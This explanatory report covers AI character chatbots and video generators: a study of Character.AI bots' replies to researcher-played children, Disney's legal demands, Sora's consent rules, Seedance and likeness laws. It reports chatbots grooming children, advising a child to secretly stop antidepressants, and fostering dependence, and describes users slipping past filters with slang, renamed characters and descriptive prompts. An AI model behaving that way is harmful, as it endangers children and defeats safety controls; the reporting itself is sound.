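Two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, ran the study and published it that month as *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025). Adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened a Character.AI account for each. Emma was a lonely 13-year-old with autism and depression who loved *Star Wars*. Amir was a 14-year-old Marvel fan whose family had just moved to a new state. Each account gave the child's correct age except Olivia's. She was 12, but the researchers registered her as 13 because Character.AI did not accept anyone younger, and she told each chatbot that she was 12.

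For each child, the researchers chose ten chatbots that would probably appeal to that child and had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each of the 50 chatbots for fifteen minutes and mentioned the child's age within the first five minutes. They dropped those that gave only perfunctory or repetitive replies and had longer conversations with the other 26. Either the researcher or the chatbot could be the first to raise a sensitive topic.

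In about 50 hours of conversation, the researchers recorded 669 harmful replies, or one roughly every four and a half minutes.

| Type of harm | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | A 34-year-old art teacher told Olivia he had romantic feelings for her |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Gwen Stacy, from the *Spider-Man* stories, told Amir how to sneak his phone into school so they could talk |
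| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | Zoro, a pirate from the series *One Piece*, suggested faking Emma's kidnapping and sending her parents a ransom note |
| Mental health risks | 58 | Rey, the *Star Wars* heroine, encouraged Emma to stop taking her antidepressants |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | A chatbot of the internet personality Sam Hyde helped 15-year-old Connor plan to humiliate a transgender classmate |

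Judging by their names, about 15 of the 50 chatbots were Disney characters or groups of them, including Moana and Maui, Han Solo and several of the Avengers. In one of the most dangerous conversations, Emma described serious symptoms and said a doctor had prescribed the antidepressants, but Rey told her she was too young for them. Rey then suggested that she hide the pill while eating, pretend to have swallowed it, and be careful how she behaved around her parents. Eeyore, from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, told Emma that the only two guests at her birthday party had come to mock her. Maui accused a 12-year-old of sexually harassing Moana, according to AM 1280 The Patriot's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report*.

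The groups printed four conversations at length as examples of grooming, and none of them involved a Disney character. Three of the adults were stock figures whom no studio owned: the art teacher, a stepsister and a 21-year-old artist on a beach. The fourth was the hero of *Doctor Who*. The full transcripts, which the groups put online, may also contain sexual conversations with Disney's characters, but the printed examples suggest that the worst cases mostly involved characters outside Disney's catalogue.

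Character.AI already had filters that applied to every kind of chatbot, and they cut off several sexual scenes. When Emma tried to tell Eeyore that she scratched herself, a filter blocked the message and offered her a helpline. She then wrote that she hung out with her friend "Blithe", which is slang for self-harm, and Eeyore replied that this sounded nice. When a therapist chatbot asked Emma how old she was, the service stopped her from typing "13". These are faults in the system behind all the characters, so deleting Eeyore would not fix them. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* describes separate tests in which testers easily got around Character.AI's special protections for teenagers.

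The study is much better evidence that these conversations could happen than of how often they did. The researchers counted harmful replies but not total replies, so readers can't calculate what share was harmful. They spent most of their time on the more talkative chatbots, and they often led the conversation. For example, Olivia told the art teacher that she had a crush on him too, and Amir suggested sneaking the phone into school. A real child might do either. The adults playing these children had consulted parents and looked at records of real children's chats, but they were still guessing how such a child would talk.

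The categories are also broad. Grooming includes flirting and excessive praise as well as simulated sex with a child, and each counts as one harmful reply. The two groups did not compare the results with those from adult accounts or other chatbot services. They campaign for children's safety and concluded that Character.AI should admit only adults, so they had some reason to lean towards counting replies as harmful, although they published the transcripts so others can check their judgement. Rey's advice could still seriously harm a child who followed it.

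The study also cannot show how much of Character.AI's traffic involved Disney, because the researchers had made Olivia a fan of Disney films, Emma of *Star Wars* and Amir of Marvel, all of which Disney owns, and then chose chatbots to match. In a list of topics for further research, they noted that many chatbots used companies' intellectual property and gave searches for Moana and the X-Men as examples. A studio lawyer reading the study would have seen grounds for a legal claim as well as a scandal.

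### What Disney alleged and what it wanted

Axios' *Scoop* first reported the letter and said it referred to the study. Disney accused Character.AI of infringing its copyrights and trademarks by systematically reproducing its characters and making money from them without permission. Newbold's *Disney take the AI ground* names Luke Skywalker, Yoda and C-3PO among the characters on the service and quotes a long passage of the letter. In that passage, Disney also alleged that Character.AI had apparently trained on its works without permission.

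Disney's trademark argument was that consumers, including vulnerable young people, would be deceived into believing that they were talking to its characters and that it had licensed and endorsed them. White brought the same kind of false-endorsement claim against Samsung, but here a company was making it on behalf of its brand. The claim is fairly plausible for a 13-year-old who finds Moana's name and picture on a commercial app. Both Disney and the child are better off if the child knows that Disney has not checked what Moana says.

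Disney then said that the infringing chatbots were, in some cases, "sexually exploitive and otherwise harmful and dangerous to children," and that they were badly damaging its reputation. *Disney Sent Cease and Desist Letter to AI Chatbot Company* (Gretchen, 2025) reports that, in a passage Deadline obtained, Disney accused Character.AI of giving its characters a "sadistic and perverted twist" by engaging young people in conversations about sex, self-harm and deceit. Axios concluded from the letter that Disney was worried about long-term damage to its brand as well as about money.

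The allegations are more useful for a trademark claim than for Disney's copyright claim, which did not depend on them. Trademark law allows the owner of a famous mark to sue over tarnishment, meaning an association that harms the mark's reputation, even if nobody is confused about who made the product. The allegations would also help Disney get an injunction. Judge Lee had refused to stop Anthropic from training on song lyrics because money could make up for any harm to the publishers. Disney could argue that money would not restore parents' trust in characters such as Eeyore. In both arguments, what happened to the child matters legally as evidence of the injury to Disney.

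Disney demanded that Character.AI immediately stop the copyright and trademark violations and confirm in writing that it would do so. Otherwise, Disney would take "all necessary means" to protect its property, brands and reputation. In the published passages, Disney did not ask Character.AI to check users' ages, retrain its model or do anything about the art teacher. Disney had no legal right over the art teacher, but it could have asked for safety measures as a condition of dropping its threat, much as the music publishers had obtained promises about Anthropic's future models, and nothing suggests that it tried.

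Axios inferred from the letter and Disney's lawsuits that Disney expects AI companies to look for its characters themselves rather than wait for complaints. That would extend protection to chatbots of Rey that Disney's lawyers never found, but not to characters outside Disney's catalogue.

The letter may have helped users indirectly. The Kentucky Attorney General later quoted Disney's allegation about danger to children in a legal complaint against Character.AI. A state official can seek changes for all users, and the official's case looks stronger when a famous company agrees that the chatbots are dangerous, even though Disney relied on someone else's study.

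### Character.AI's answer

Character.AI's spokesperson described the characters as interactive fan fiction and said users had created all of them. The spokesperson added that it was "always up to rightsholders to decide how people may interact with their IP", and that the company wanted to help owners create "controlled, engaging and revenue-generating experiences".

The first part of this answer protects the company legally. If users made the characters, Character.AI can present itself as a host that removes whatever owners report. The second part gives rights holders more than the law does, because a studio cannot decide whether people may parody its characters or write about them. Character.AI gave up little by saying this, and it might have won some licences. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to Character.AI's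 intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

The spokesperson offered rights holders control over their characters but did not address Rey's advice about antidepressants. Anyone reading the statement would think the dispute was about permission.

### What went and what probably came back

Neither Disney nor Character.AI told reporters how many characters were removed, and press accounts describe the removal differently. TheWrap's *Disney Hits Character.AI With Cease-and-Desist Over Unauthorized Character Use* reported that Character.AI had taken down the copyrighted Disney characters. CNBC's account, republished in Newsio's *Disney sent cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025), reported that it had removed "the characters mentioned in the letter". The two descriptions could cover very different numbers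 of characters. Character.AI advertised more than 10 million characters, and any user could make another Rey, so a list drawn up by Disney's lawyers would have missed some.

An earlier removal suggests what happened after Character.AI removed Disney's characters. TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* reports that the company deleted chatbots of Harry Potter and of Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*, and said it would add the characters to its blocklists. Chatbots with the exact names mostly disappeared, but "Harold Putter" and "Dany Dragonlady" remained. A user who wanted Rey back could presumably call her something else and describe a young scavenger on a desert planet who fights with a staff, and the model would still easily match that description to her.

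Renaming the Rey chatbot weakens the trademark claim, makes the chatbot harder for Disney to find, and gives fans their character back, but it may not help Emma. The underlying model could still give the same advice about antidepressants, and now neither Disney nor a parent searching for "Rey" is likely to notice.

There is much less evidence about how users reacted to the removal. Axios, TheWrap and Newsio quoted Disney and Character.AI but none of the characters' users. After the earlier removal, TechRadar doubted that the app would stay popular, since many people came for figures from their favourite films and books. *Character.AI and the quest for immersion in fan fiction practices* helps explain why users might mind. It traces the chatbots back to self-insert fan fiction, in which readers write themselves into a story, and argues that talking with a character in real time deepens their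 emotional engagement.

Amir's chats with Gwen Stacy show what a sudden removal could mean for someone who has become attached to a character. Gwen told him that he was never alone and that she would always be there for him. When he said he didn't need the kids at school because he had her, she agreed that they made an unstoppable team. Amir was an adult researcher, but a real boy in his position might open the app and find her gone because one company had sent another a letter. He would lose the character he considered his only friend, with no say in the decision and perhaps no warning.

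Losing Gwen might still be good for Amir. She had offered to help him hide his phone at school, and her constant reassurance gave him less reason to make friends there. But someone trying to help him would probably end the relationship gradually, remind him that Gwen was a computer program and encourage him to talk to his parents. Character.AI had no reason to delay when Disney had good cause to want her removed at once.

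### Did the law require removal?

Character.AI gave in to the threat in Disney's letter before any court had ruled on Disney's claims. Creative Bloq's *Disney's stand against Character.AI is a small win for artists over AI* takes the quick compliance as a sign that some AI companies fear they are in the wrong. That may be so, but a company confident of winning might well have done the same, because deleting some characters is much cheaper than fighting Disney.

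Herrera, whose note on character chatbots starts from this letter, thinks Disney was right about infringement. Her reasons for holding the platform liable rather than the user all apply to Rey. A fan may have written a few lines about Rey's personality, but Character.AI's model composed every reply. Character.AI delivered the replies to Emma through its own app, and only Character.AI could alter the model or switch Rey off.

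If a court accepted this, the company could hardly rely on *Cox* or on the safe harbour for hosts, because both concern what users do. Keeping Rey online after receiving the letter would also make any infringement look wilful, which raises the possible damages.

Character.AI would answer that the fan chose, described and published Rey, and that Emma's messages prompted each reply. Anthropic makes a similar argument about people who ask Claude for lyrics, and no court has settled it. Herrera is therefore arguing for how judges should decide who is liable, and she considers it unclear whether platforms have to remove such characters.

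The way courts define a character supports her view that the chatbots infringe. Under *Towle*, much of what Disney owns in Rey is a consistent set of traits. Duan, a legal scholar, would go further and protect only characters that have personality and agency, because readers identify with characters who think and act as people do. A chatbot copies those qualities. Rey would still be protected under Duan's test, although the Batmobile might lose its copyright.

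The best reply is fair use. A fan could say that the film tells a fixed story about Rey, while the chatbot lets a girl from another town join her on the desert planet and decide what happens next. Most of the dialogue is new, and the fan took a name, a picture and some traits but copied no scenes. People won't skip a *Star Wars* film because they have chatted with Rey, and someone who talks to her for weeks is probably more likely to buy a ticket. Publishers and studios have tolerated written fan fiction for decades, often to their benefit.

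This argument is quite persuasive for a fan who writes stories at home for free, but weaker for a company that runs millions of such conversations as a business. Fan scholars call a work transformative when it adds new perspectives to a story, but judges ask for more. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that new meaning alone does not justify a commercial use that serves much the same purpose as the original. A faithful chatbot of Rey has the same purpose as the original character, which is to entertain *Star Wars* fans.

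Character.AI also damaged its own case on market effect. Judges consider whether a use harms sales of the original or undercuts licences that the owner could reasonably sell. The company had just told reporters that owners could earn revenue from interactive versions of their characters. Darth Vader had been talking to *Fortnite* players since May, so this market existed. Disney later signed an agreement that lets users make AI videos and images with its characters, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*.

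Character.AI would therefore probably have lost in court over a Rey chatbot that used the character's name, picture and manner. It would have had a decent chance with a parody of Darth Vader, or with a new character in a similar galaxy. A blanket removal takes down the parody along with Rey, and neither company had much reason to separate them. A court that accepted a fair use defense would have left even a dangerous Rey chatbot online unless another law applied.

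### An invented example

Nobody has published the numbers needed to work out how a removal like this affects safety, so these figures are invented. Suppose a service has 1,000 equally popular chatbots, and 100 of them copy one studio's characters. Ten of those 100 are unsafe for children, as are 72 of the other 900, so 82 of the 1,000 are unsafe, or 8.2 per cent.

In a hypothetical service with 1,000 chatbots, 82 are unsafe. A studio complains about the 100 that use its characters, ten of which are unsafe, and the service removes all 100. This completely solves the studio's problem but barely changes the risk to children. Of the 900 chatbots that remain, 72 are unsafe. If users spread evenly across them, 80 out of 1,000 children who each talk to one chatbot will have an unsafe one, compared with 82 before the removal.

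The fall is small because most of the displaced children meet the same risk somewhere else. When they spread out evenly, it follows a simple formula:

*fall in the unsafe share = s × (c − r)*

Here *s* is the studio's share of all conversations, *c* is the unsafe share of its characters and *r* is the unsafe share of the rest. In the example this is 0.1 × (0.10 − 0.08), or 0.2 percentage points. The result would be negative if the studio's characters were safer than the others, which could easily happen with a company whose films are mostly for children. Removing them would then make the service more dangerous on average.

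Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results. All these figures are invented too.

| What is different | Unsafe share before | Unsafe share after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| The studio's characters account for 40% of conversations | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| 30 of the studio's 100 characters are unsafe | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| Half the removed characters return under new names | 8.2% | 8.1% |
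| The displaced users choose riskier chatbots, 20% of which are unsafe | 8.2% | 9.2% |
| The service removes nothing but makes half of all its unsafe chatbots safe | 8.2% | 4.1% |

The first thing to find out is how much time children spent with Disney's characters, which Character.AI's own records would show. The study cannot be used to estimate this because the researchers deliberately chose so many Disney characters. The second is whether those characters were more dangerous than others. The study might help here, since anyone could count each chatbot's harmful replies in the transcripts, but the answer would be rough because the researchers didn't ask Rey and the art teacher the same questions.

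Where the users went is at least as important. A girl who loses Prince Ben, a Disney character offered on the service as "your boyfriend", may look for another boyfriend character. She could have found one like the 18-year-old character in the study who helped a 14-year-old plan to trick their parents into leaving town. Some children would give up on the app. If all 100 displaced children in the example left, 72 children would still be talking to an unsafe chatbot, ten fewer than before and eight fewer than if all 100 had stayed.

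The example also treats all unsafe chatbots as equally harmful, which may be unfair to Disney. A child who has loved Rey for years might trust her advice about medicine more than a stranger's. If an unsafe conversation with one of the studio's characters does twice as much harm as any other, total harm falls by about 13 per cent, from 92 units to 80, rather than the 2 per cent given by the simple count. Nobody seems to have measured whether children trust familiar characters more.

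The last row of the table, which represents model-level controls that Disney did not ask for, has by far the largest effect. A month later, Character.AI took a broader step and announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats. Fortune (2025) linked the ban to pressure from regulators. For a child who gave her real age, the ban covered chats with the art teacher as well as with Rey.

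## OpenAI's Sora and the move from opt-out to consent, October 2025–2026

Character.AI removed Disney's characters only after Disney wrote to it. OpenAI expected studios to make similar requests when it released Sora 2, a model that made short videos with sound from written prompts, and an app for sharing them on September 30, 2025. Within three weeks, it had promised to reverse this arrangement. The dispute was mostly about what the product does by default, when a rights holder has made no request.

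A default can matter more than a takedown because most people never write to an AI company. In an invented example, a video app can draw 1,000 characters, each with a different owner. If asked, 700 owners would refuse permission and 300 would give it, but only one in ten ever contacts the developer. Under an opt-out rule, the app uses every character until its owner objects, so 70 owners have their characters removed and 630 have theirs used against their wishes. Under an opt-in rule, the app uses nothing until an owner agrees. This protects all 700 without their having to do anything, but the app also loses 270 characters whose owners would have given permission. Switching from opt-out to opt-in therefore changes the outcome for 900 characters, compared with one for a single takedown.

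Opt-in is not always the better rule. If 700 owners were happy to share their characters, 300 objected, and only one in ten of each group acted on their preference, opt-out would go against the wishes of 270 owners and opt-in against those of 630. These counts leave out the people making the videos, some of whom want a character because its owner would hate the result.

### Characters, the living and the dead

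OpenAI began with separate rules for copyright and likeness, as its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Wall Street Journal in remarks quoted by Music Business Worldwide. Sora could depict fictional characters unless their owners opted out. Studios and talent agencies learned of this only about a week before the launch, according to Babu (2025), in *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out*. *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (Barkin, 2025) explains that OpenAI offered no blanket opt-out, so owners had to ask character by character or flag individual videos.

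eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* reported that Disney opted out early and Sora blocked its characters, while SpongeBob, Pikachu and Mario stayed available. The opt-out rule favored companies with lawyers like Disney's over, for example, a novelist who had never heard of Sora. Some agencies complained that OpenAI had told certain rights holders they needed to opt out and told others they didn't, according to Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out*.

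Living people had to opt in to appear in Sora videos. A user did so by recording herself speaking and filming herself from several angles, which created what OpenAI called a cameo. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), she could decide who used it, withdraw permission at any time, and see and delete every video that included her, even other people's drafts. The app was supposed to block videos of living people who had not opted in. Like GPT-4o's list of approved voices, this design protects people even if they have never complained.

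Sora gave dead public figures much less protection than living ones, because in practice its opt-in rule did not cover them. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the launch, lists blocks on public figures and on real people without a cameo, with no exception for the dead. But users could make videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X, according to NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*.

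OpenAI also had filters for sexual content, violence and self-harm. They applied no matter who appeared in the video, and were stricter when the user seemed to be under 18. In OpenAI's own tests, the filters caught 99.7 per cent of unsafe videos about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of violent ones. They also wrongly blocked 5.4 per cent of harmless videos in the self-harm tests. OpenAI had these controls in place before any studio complained about the app. It published no comparable figures for how reliably Sora blocked celebrities without a cameo, or characters whose owners had opted out.

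### Three days to a new promise

On October 3, Sam Altman changed course in *Sora update #1*, promising rights holders "more granular control" over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule for likeness, including the power to forbid any use. He said OpenAI had heard from users, rights holders and others, but he named no complainant. He also planned to share revenue with owners who let people use their characters. He wrote that many rights holders were excited about "interactive fan fiction", a phrase Character.AI's spokesperson also used in answering Disney.

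Altman had legal reasons to move quickly. In CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025), Mark Lemley, the Stanford professor who had doubted Meta's parody defence, said OpenAI was exposing itself to many copyright lawsuits. He added that losing control of what a character says and does is a problem for its owner. One Sora video showed SpongeBob cooking illegal drugs. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, objected that infringing videos were spreading on Sora and across social media. Two large talent agencies, UTA and CAA, then protested on behalf of their clients.

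Altman's post was only a promise, and he warned that some forbidden videos would get through. By October 20, OpenAI had said it would block well-known characters on Sora's public feed and delete existing videos that broke the new policy, according to Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025). Unlike the launch rule, this one would cover owners who had never written to OpenAI. Because it is limited to well-known characters, it would protect Nintendo's Mario but probably not the hero of a webcomic with 3,000 readers, even though her creator is less able than Nintendo to search for copies.

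The new controls were also easy to evade, and Creative Bloq reported that users quickly did so. Graves (2025), in *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, gives the example of asking for a character who looks just like Winnie-the-Pooh. He and colleagues had found the same weakness in image generators a year earlier.

### The estate of Martin Luther King Jr.

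Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and acting out racist stereotypes. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop. On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced that, at the estate's request, OpenAI had paused all videos of him while it strengthened its guardrails for historical figures.

The two parties acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting such figures but wrote that public figures and their families should ultimately control their likenesses. Authorised representatives of other people could also ask OpenAI to exclude those people's likenesses. This was still opt-out, two weeks after Altman had promised something close to opt-in for fictional characters. OpenAI had no formal procedure for these requests at that point, according to The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King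 Jr. in Sora*. Tom's Guide reported that videos of Kennedy and the physicist Stephen Hawking continued to circulate.

Zelda Williams had also begged fans to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams. Her plea shows how much an opt-out rule demands of grieving relatives, who have to learn that the videos exist, usually by seeing some, and then work out whom to ask. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law-review article on Sora, objects that OpenAI left estates to search the internet for misuse that the company could have prevented.

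OpenAI may have had little legal reason to do more. In California, heirs control a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death, but the rules differ in other states. Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that a company might face little legal risk in waiting for a complaint. The pause on videos of King helped viewers as well as his family, because a realistic video of him robbing a shop can mislead people who know little about him. But it also prevented pupils from making videos in which King explains the Montgomery bus boycott.

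### Bryan Cranston finds a fault

Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, had never made a cameo, but users of the invitation-only release produced videos with his face and voice. He told his union, SAG-AFTRA. On October 20, he, the union, OpenAI and several agencies issued a joint statement (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its guardrails, and promised to respond quickly to complaints.

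OpenAI had required living people to opt in from the start, so the written rule did not change. The problem Cranston reported was that Sora had failed to apply it. Nobody has explained how users got past the block, though describing a bald chemistry teacher who makes drugs might have been enough. Because the rule already covered all living people, a better block should help any performer, including unknown ones. King's estate had instead asked for an exception to a rule that left dead people exposed, and OpenAI granted one for King.

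The only evidence of improvement is the joint statement. SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, said the policy had to last and wanted the law to require it. All the signatories endorsed a federal bill on digital replicas. The union's Duncan Crabtree-Ireland had already told NPR that rights holders could not find every use of their material.

### Disney's licence and the end of Sora

On December 11, Disney announced that it would become the first major company to license its characters to Sora. The three-year agreement covered more than 200 animated, masked and creature characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and *Star Wars*, with their costumes, vehicles and settings. Users could put them in short videos and in pictures made with ChatGPT, and some of the videos would appear on Disney+.

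The agreement excluded actors' faces and voices. Users could therefore generate Darth Vader in his mask, or Luke Skywalker as a cartoon, but not Mark Hamill. Woody from *Toy Story* could appear, but not with his actor's voice. This avoided a conflict between studio and actors like the one in the *Cheers* case.

Disney was also to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later. OpenAI would have paid for the characters entirely in warrants, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney would have earned more if OpenAI prospered, so it would have had some reason to avoid a public fight over what Mickey Mouse did in a video.

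OpenAI committed to "age-appropriate policies and other reasonable controls across the service". This commitment would have covered characters Disney didn't own, which is more than Disney appears to have asked of Character.AI. Both companies also said they would maintain strong controls against illegal or harmful content. However, OpenAI described its commitment as continuing what it already did, and the announcement set no failure rate, testing schedule or penalty. The companies had not yet negotiated the final contract, which might have been stricter.

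OpenAI and Disney probably never completed their deal. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora and that the two companies were ending their partnership. City AM's *OpenAI shuts Sora and drops Disney deal in AI reset* describes the deal as over before it had properly begun. Michael Traube, a lawyer quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, could not find a licence on file and guessed that it would have contained few limits. Disney intended to work with other AI platforms instead, according to Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026).

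The app closed on April 26, and OpenAI set September 24 as the closing date for the version other businesses could build on. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, OpenAI wanted to put its resources into more profitable products. Rights holders had changed Sora's rules, but they don't seem to have caused its closure.

OpenAI loosened one of those rules before Sora's shutdown. At launch, it restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people. The day before the shutdown news, OpenAI said in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that users could turn photographs of family and friends into videos if they attested that everyone shown had consented. It filtered these videos more strictly than cameos, and more strictly still if they showed a child. The blocks on public figures remained, but an ordinary person's consent now depended on the word of whoever uploaded the photograph. Unlike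 famous people, ordinary people also had no union or agents to watch for such changes.

### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a video model, Seedance 2.0, in February 2026. Ruairi Robinson, a film director, posted a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt and said it had taken a two-line prompt. Users also made videos of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob. Disney accused ByteDance of a "smash-and-grab", and both Disney and Paramount Skydance sent cease-and-desist letters. By February 16, ByteDance had promised to block famous characters and fake videos of celebrities, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026).

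ByteDance gave no details, and the studios were not satisfied. Netflix, Warner Bros. Discovery and Sony Pictures also sent letters. On February 20, the MPA sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, demanding a written list of specific steps within a week, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The MPA blamed ByteDance rather than its users, because the company had trained the model on studio films and released it without safeguards. Sora's first month fits Warner Bros.' complaint, reported in The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026), that AI companies had done this before, infringing copyright to attract attention and adding protections after lawyers wrote to them.

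The Motion Picture Association and ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding on August 17. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) reported that the memorandum sets out a framework for guardrails on Seedance and Seedream, ByteDance's image model, in services including TikTok and the video editor CapCut. According to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026), ByteDance said its newer models already had stronger protections.

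The pressure produced a promise from ByteDance, a developer based in China, in days and an agreement in six months. ByteDance's American business probably explains much of this. The memorandum also covers the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States, where a federal judge could enforce an injunction. A foreign developer that had no American customers and published its model for anyone to download would have much less to lose by ignoring a similar letter, and users could remove any safeguards it added.

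It is less clear what changed in the videos. A memorandum of understanding is usually less binding than a contract, and the evidence that Seedance improved comes from ByteDance. The agreement is between ByteDance and the studios. It does not include Cruise and Pitt, who were depicted in the video that started the dispute, or the owners of the Japanese anime characters whose use in Seedance videos led Japan to open an investigation.

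### Permission for what?

Sora's rules mostly treated consent as a yes or a no. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too crude. All five researchers work at Sony AI, whose parent company owns a film studio and a music business, so Sony would gain from the controls they propose. Their case against opt-out is still strong. An owner can't find every copy of a work online or contact every AI developer, and has to rely on developers to honour opt-out requests. They also argue that opting out after training is too late, because the model has already learned from the work.

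They then argue that a single work often has several rights holders. A song's singers, songwriter, producer and record label may each want something different. A video of the starship captain might need permission from the composer of the theme music as well as from the studio and the actor.

People may welcome some uses of their likeness or work and hate others. From October 5, OpenAI let people give Sora instructions restricting the kinds of video in which their cameos appeared, and a later setting limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. Hutiri and colleagues want similar conditions for creative works, which the software would check at each request.

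In the proposed system, one AI agent reads the user's prompt and picks out any specific person or work. Another agent looks these up in a consent registry, a database where rights holders record what they allow and for how long. In the paper's example, a user requests Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. Grimes lets people combine her voice only with their own original songs, so the system refuses and explains how to change the request. It would also refuse because the song isn't in the registry. If the request had passed, the system would have recorded the use so that Grimes could be paid.

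Conditions let Grimes allow the amateur songwriter and refuse the cover version, whereas a yes-or-no rule would have made her treat both the same way. An actor could use the same system to set the kind of limits a licence can contain, without negotiating a separate contract with every developer.

### The cost of asking

The more owners a work has, the less likely they are to all agree. If four owners each independently agree to 80 per cent of requests, all four will agree to about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to resolve conflicts between owners, who should run the registry, or how accurately software could check the conditions. They also expect well-known artists to benefit most, because users ask for them by name. Large developers would also have an advantage, because they can more easily afford to build such a system and negotiate with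 Disney.

These drawbacks are easiest to justify for realistic videos of living people, because the harm from a fake can be severe, the person can record a cameo, and most people would presumably want the chance to decide. But even here, Sora's policy meant that nobody could make a realistic video mocking a president unless he had first agreed to appear. Graves worries that Donald Trump could pressure AI companies into refusing to ridicule him. Under an opt-in rule he would not need to, because the app would block such videos until he agreed to appear.

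The right default is less clear for the dead. An opt-in rule would have spared King's and Williams's families, but it would also prevent depictions of people who left no traceable heirs. California's right ends after 70 years, but OpenAI's statement about King mentioned no time limit, so an opt-in rule could give families control for longer than the law does. A rule based on how a likeness is used would suit historical figures better. OpenAI could have blocked realistic scenes of King committing invented crimes and allowed a labelled classroom film, although its software would sometimes have mistaken one for the other.

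Parody fares worst under opt-in because owners will often refuse to approve jokes about themselves. The Supreme Court noted in *Campbell* that creators are unlikely to license attacks on their own work. Hutiri and colleagues observe that the law sometimes permits a use regardless of the owner's wishes, and give worship services as an example. But the checks they describe depend on the owner's consent and include no step for allowing a lawful parody after a refusal. These checks would also let artists restrict imitation of their style, which copyright generally does not prohibit.

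Fans also lose something. Studios had tolerated fan fiction by neither approving it nor suing over it, but a filter makes that hard to maintain because the developer has to allow or block each request. Altman hoped owners would allow their characters to be used in return for a share of the revenue, and Disney was prepared to do so for about 200 characters. A fan of a minor character outside that list would have depended on Disney to add it.

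## Voice and likeness bills and lawsuits, 2024–November 2026

OpenAI strengthened Sora's guardrails after Bryan Cranston complained, but it could have loosened them again at any time. A schoolteacher with the same complaint would have had no union to negotiate for her. Legislators have been trying since 2024, before Cranston complained, to protect people more generally by giving them a legal right over digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made copies of a real person's voice or appearance.

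### Tennessee, California and Denmark

Tennessee acted first with its ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security), which took effect in July 2024. A 1984 state law, passed after years of litigation over Elvis Presley's image, already covered names, photographs and likenesses. The new act added voices, including simulated ones, so a Tennessee singer could rely on the statute if an advertiser hired someone to imitate her voice, as happened to Bette Midler. It also lets people sue whoever supplies software mainly meant to copy a particular person without permission. A record company can sue on behalf of an artist it has under exclusive contract.

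California passed two narrower laws that September. One voids contract clauses that allow a digital replica to do work a performer would otherwise have done in person. It applies when the clause doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union agreement. The other requires consent from a dead performer's heirs to use a digital replica of the performer in a film, television programme or sound recording, with exceptions for uses such as news, parody and satire. Heirs can collect at least $10,000 for a violation.

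In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a broader amendment to its Copyright Act, with a planned start date of March 31, 2026. It would let anyone object when somebody publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice. The protection would last for 50 years after death and would allow satire and parody. Like personality rights in China and Germany, it would cover people whose faces have no market value, although it would be part of copyright law.

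### Who would own a voice under the NO FAKES Act

Only Congress can give people in every U.S. state the same right over their voice and likeness. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, have been trying to pass the NO FAKES Act since they published a draft in 2023. The version they introduced on May 20, 2026 was the bill's fourth appearance, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee then amended it.

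The U.S. Senate's amended *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. Unlike Pennsylvania's publicity statute, it doesn't require the likeness to have commercial value. The RIAA, the record industry's trade group, promoted this broad coverage in *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes*, which describes a right for every American and "not just celebrities".

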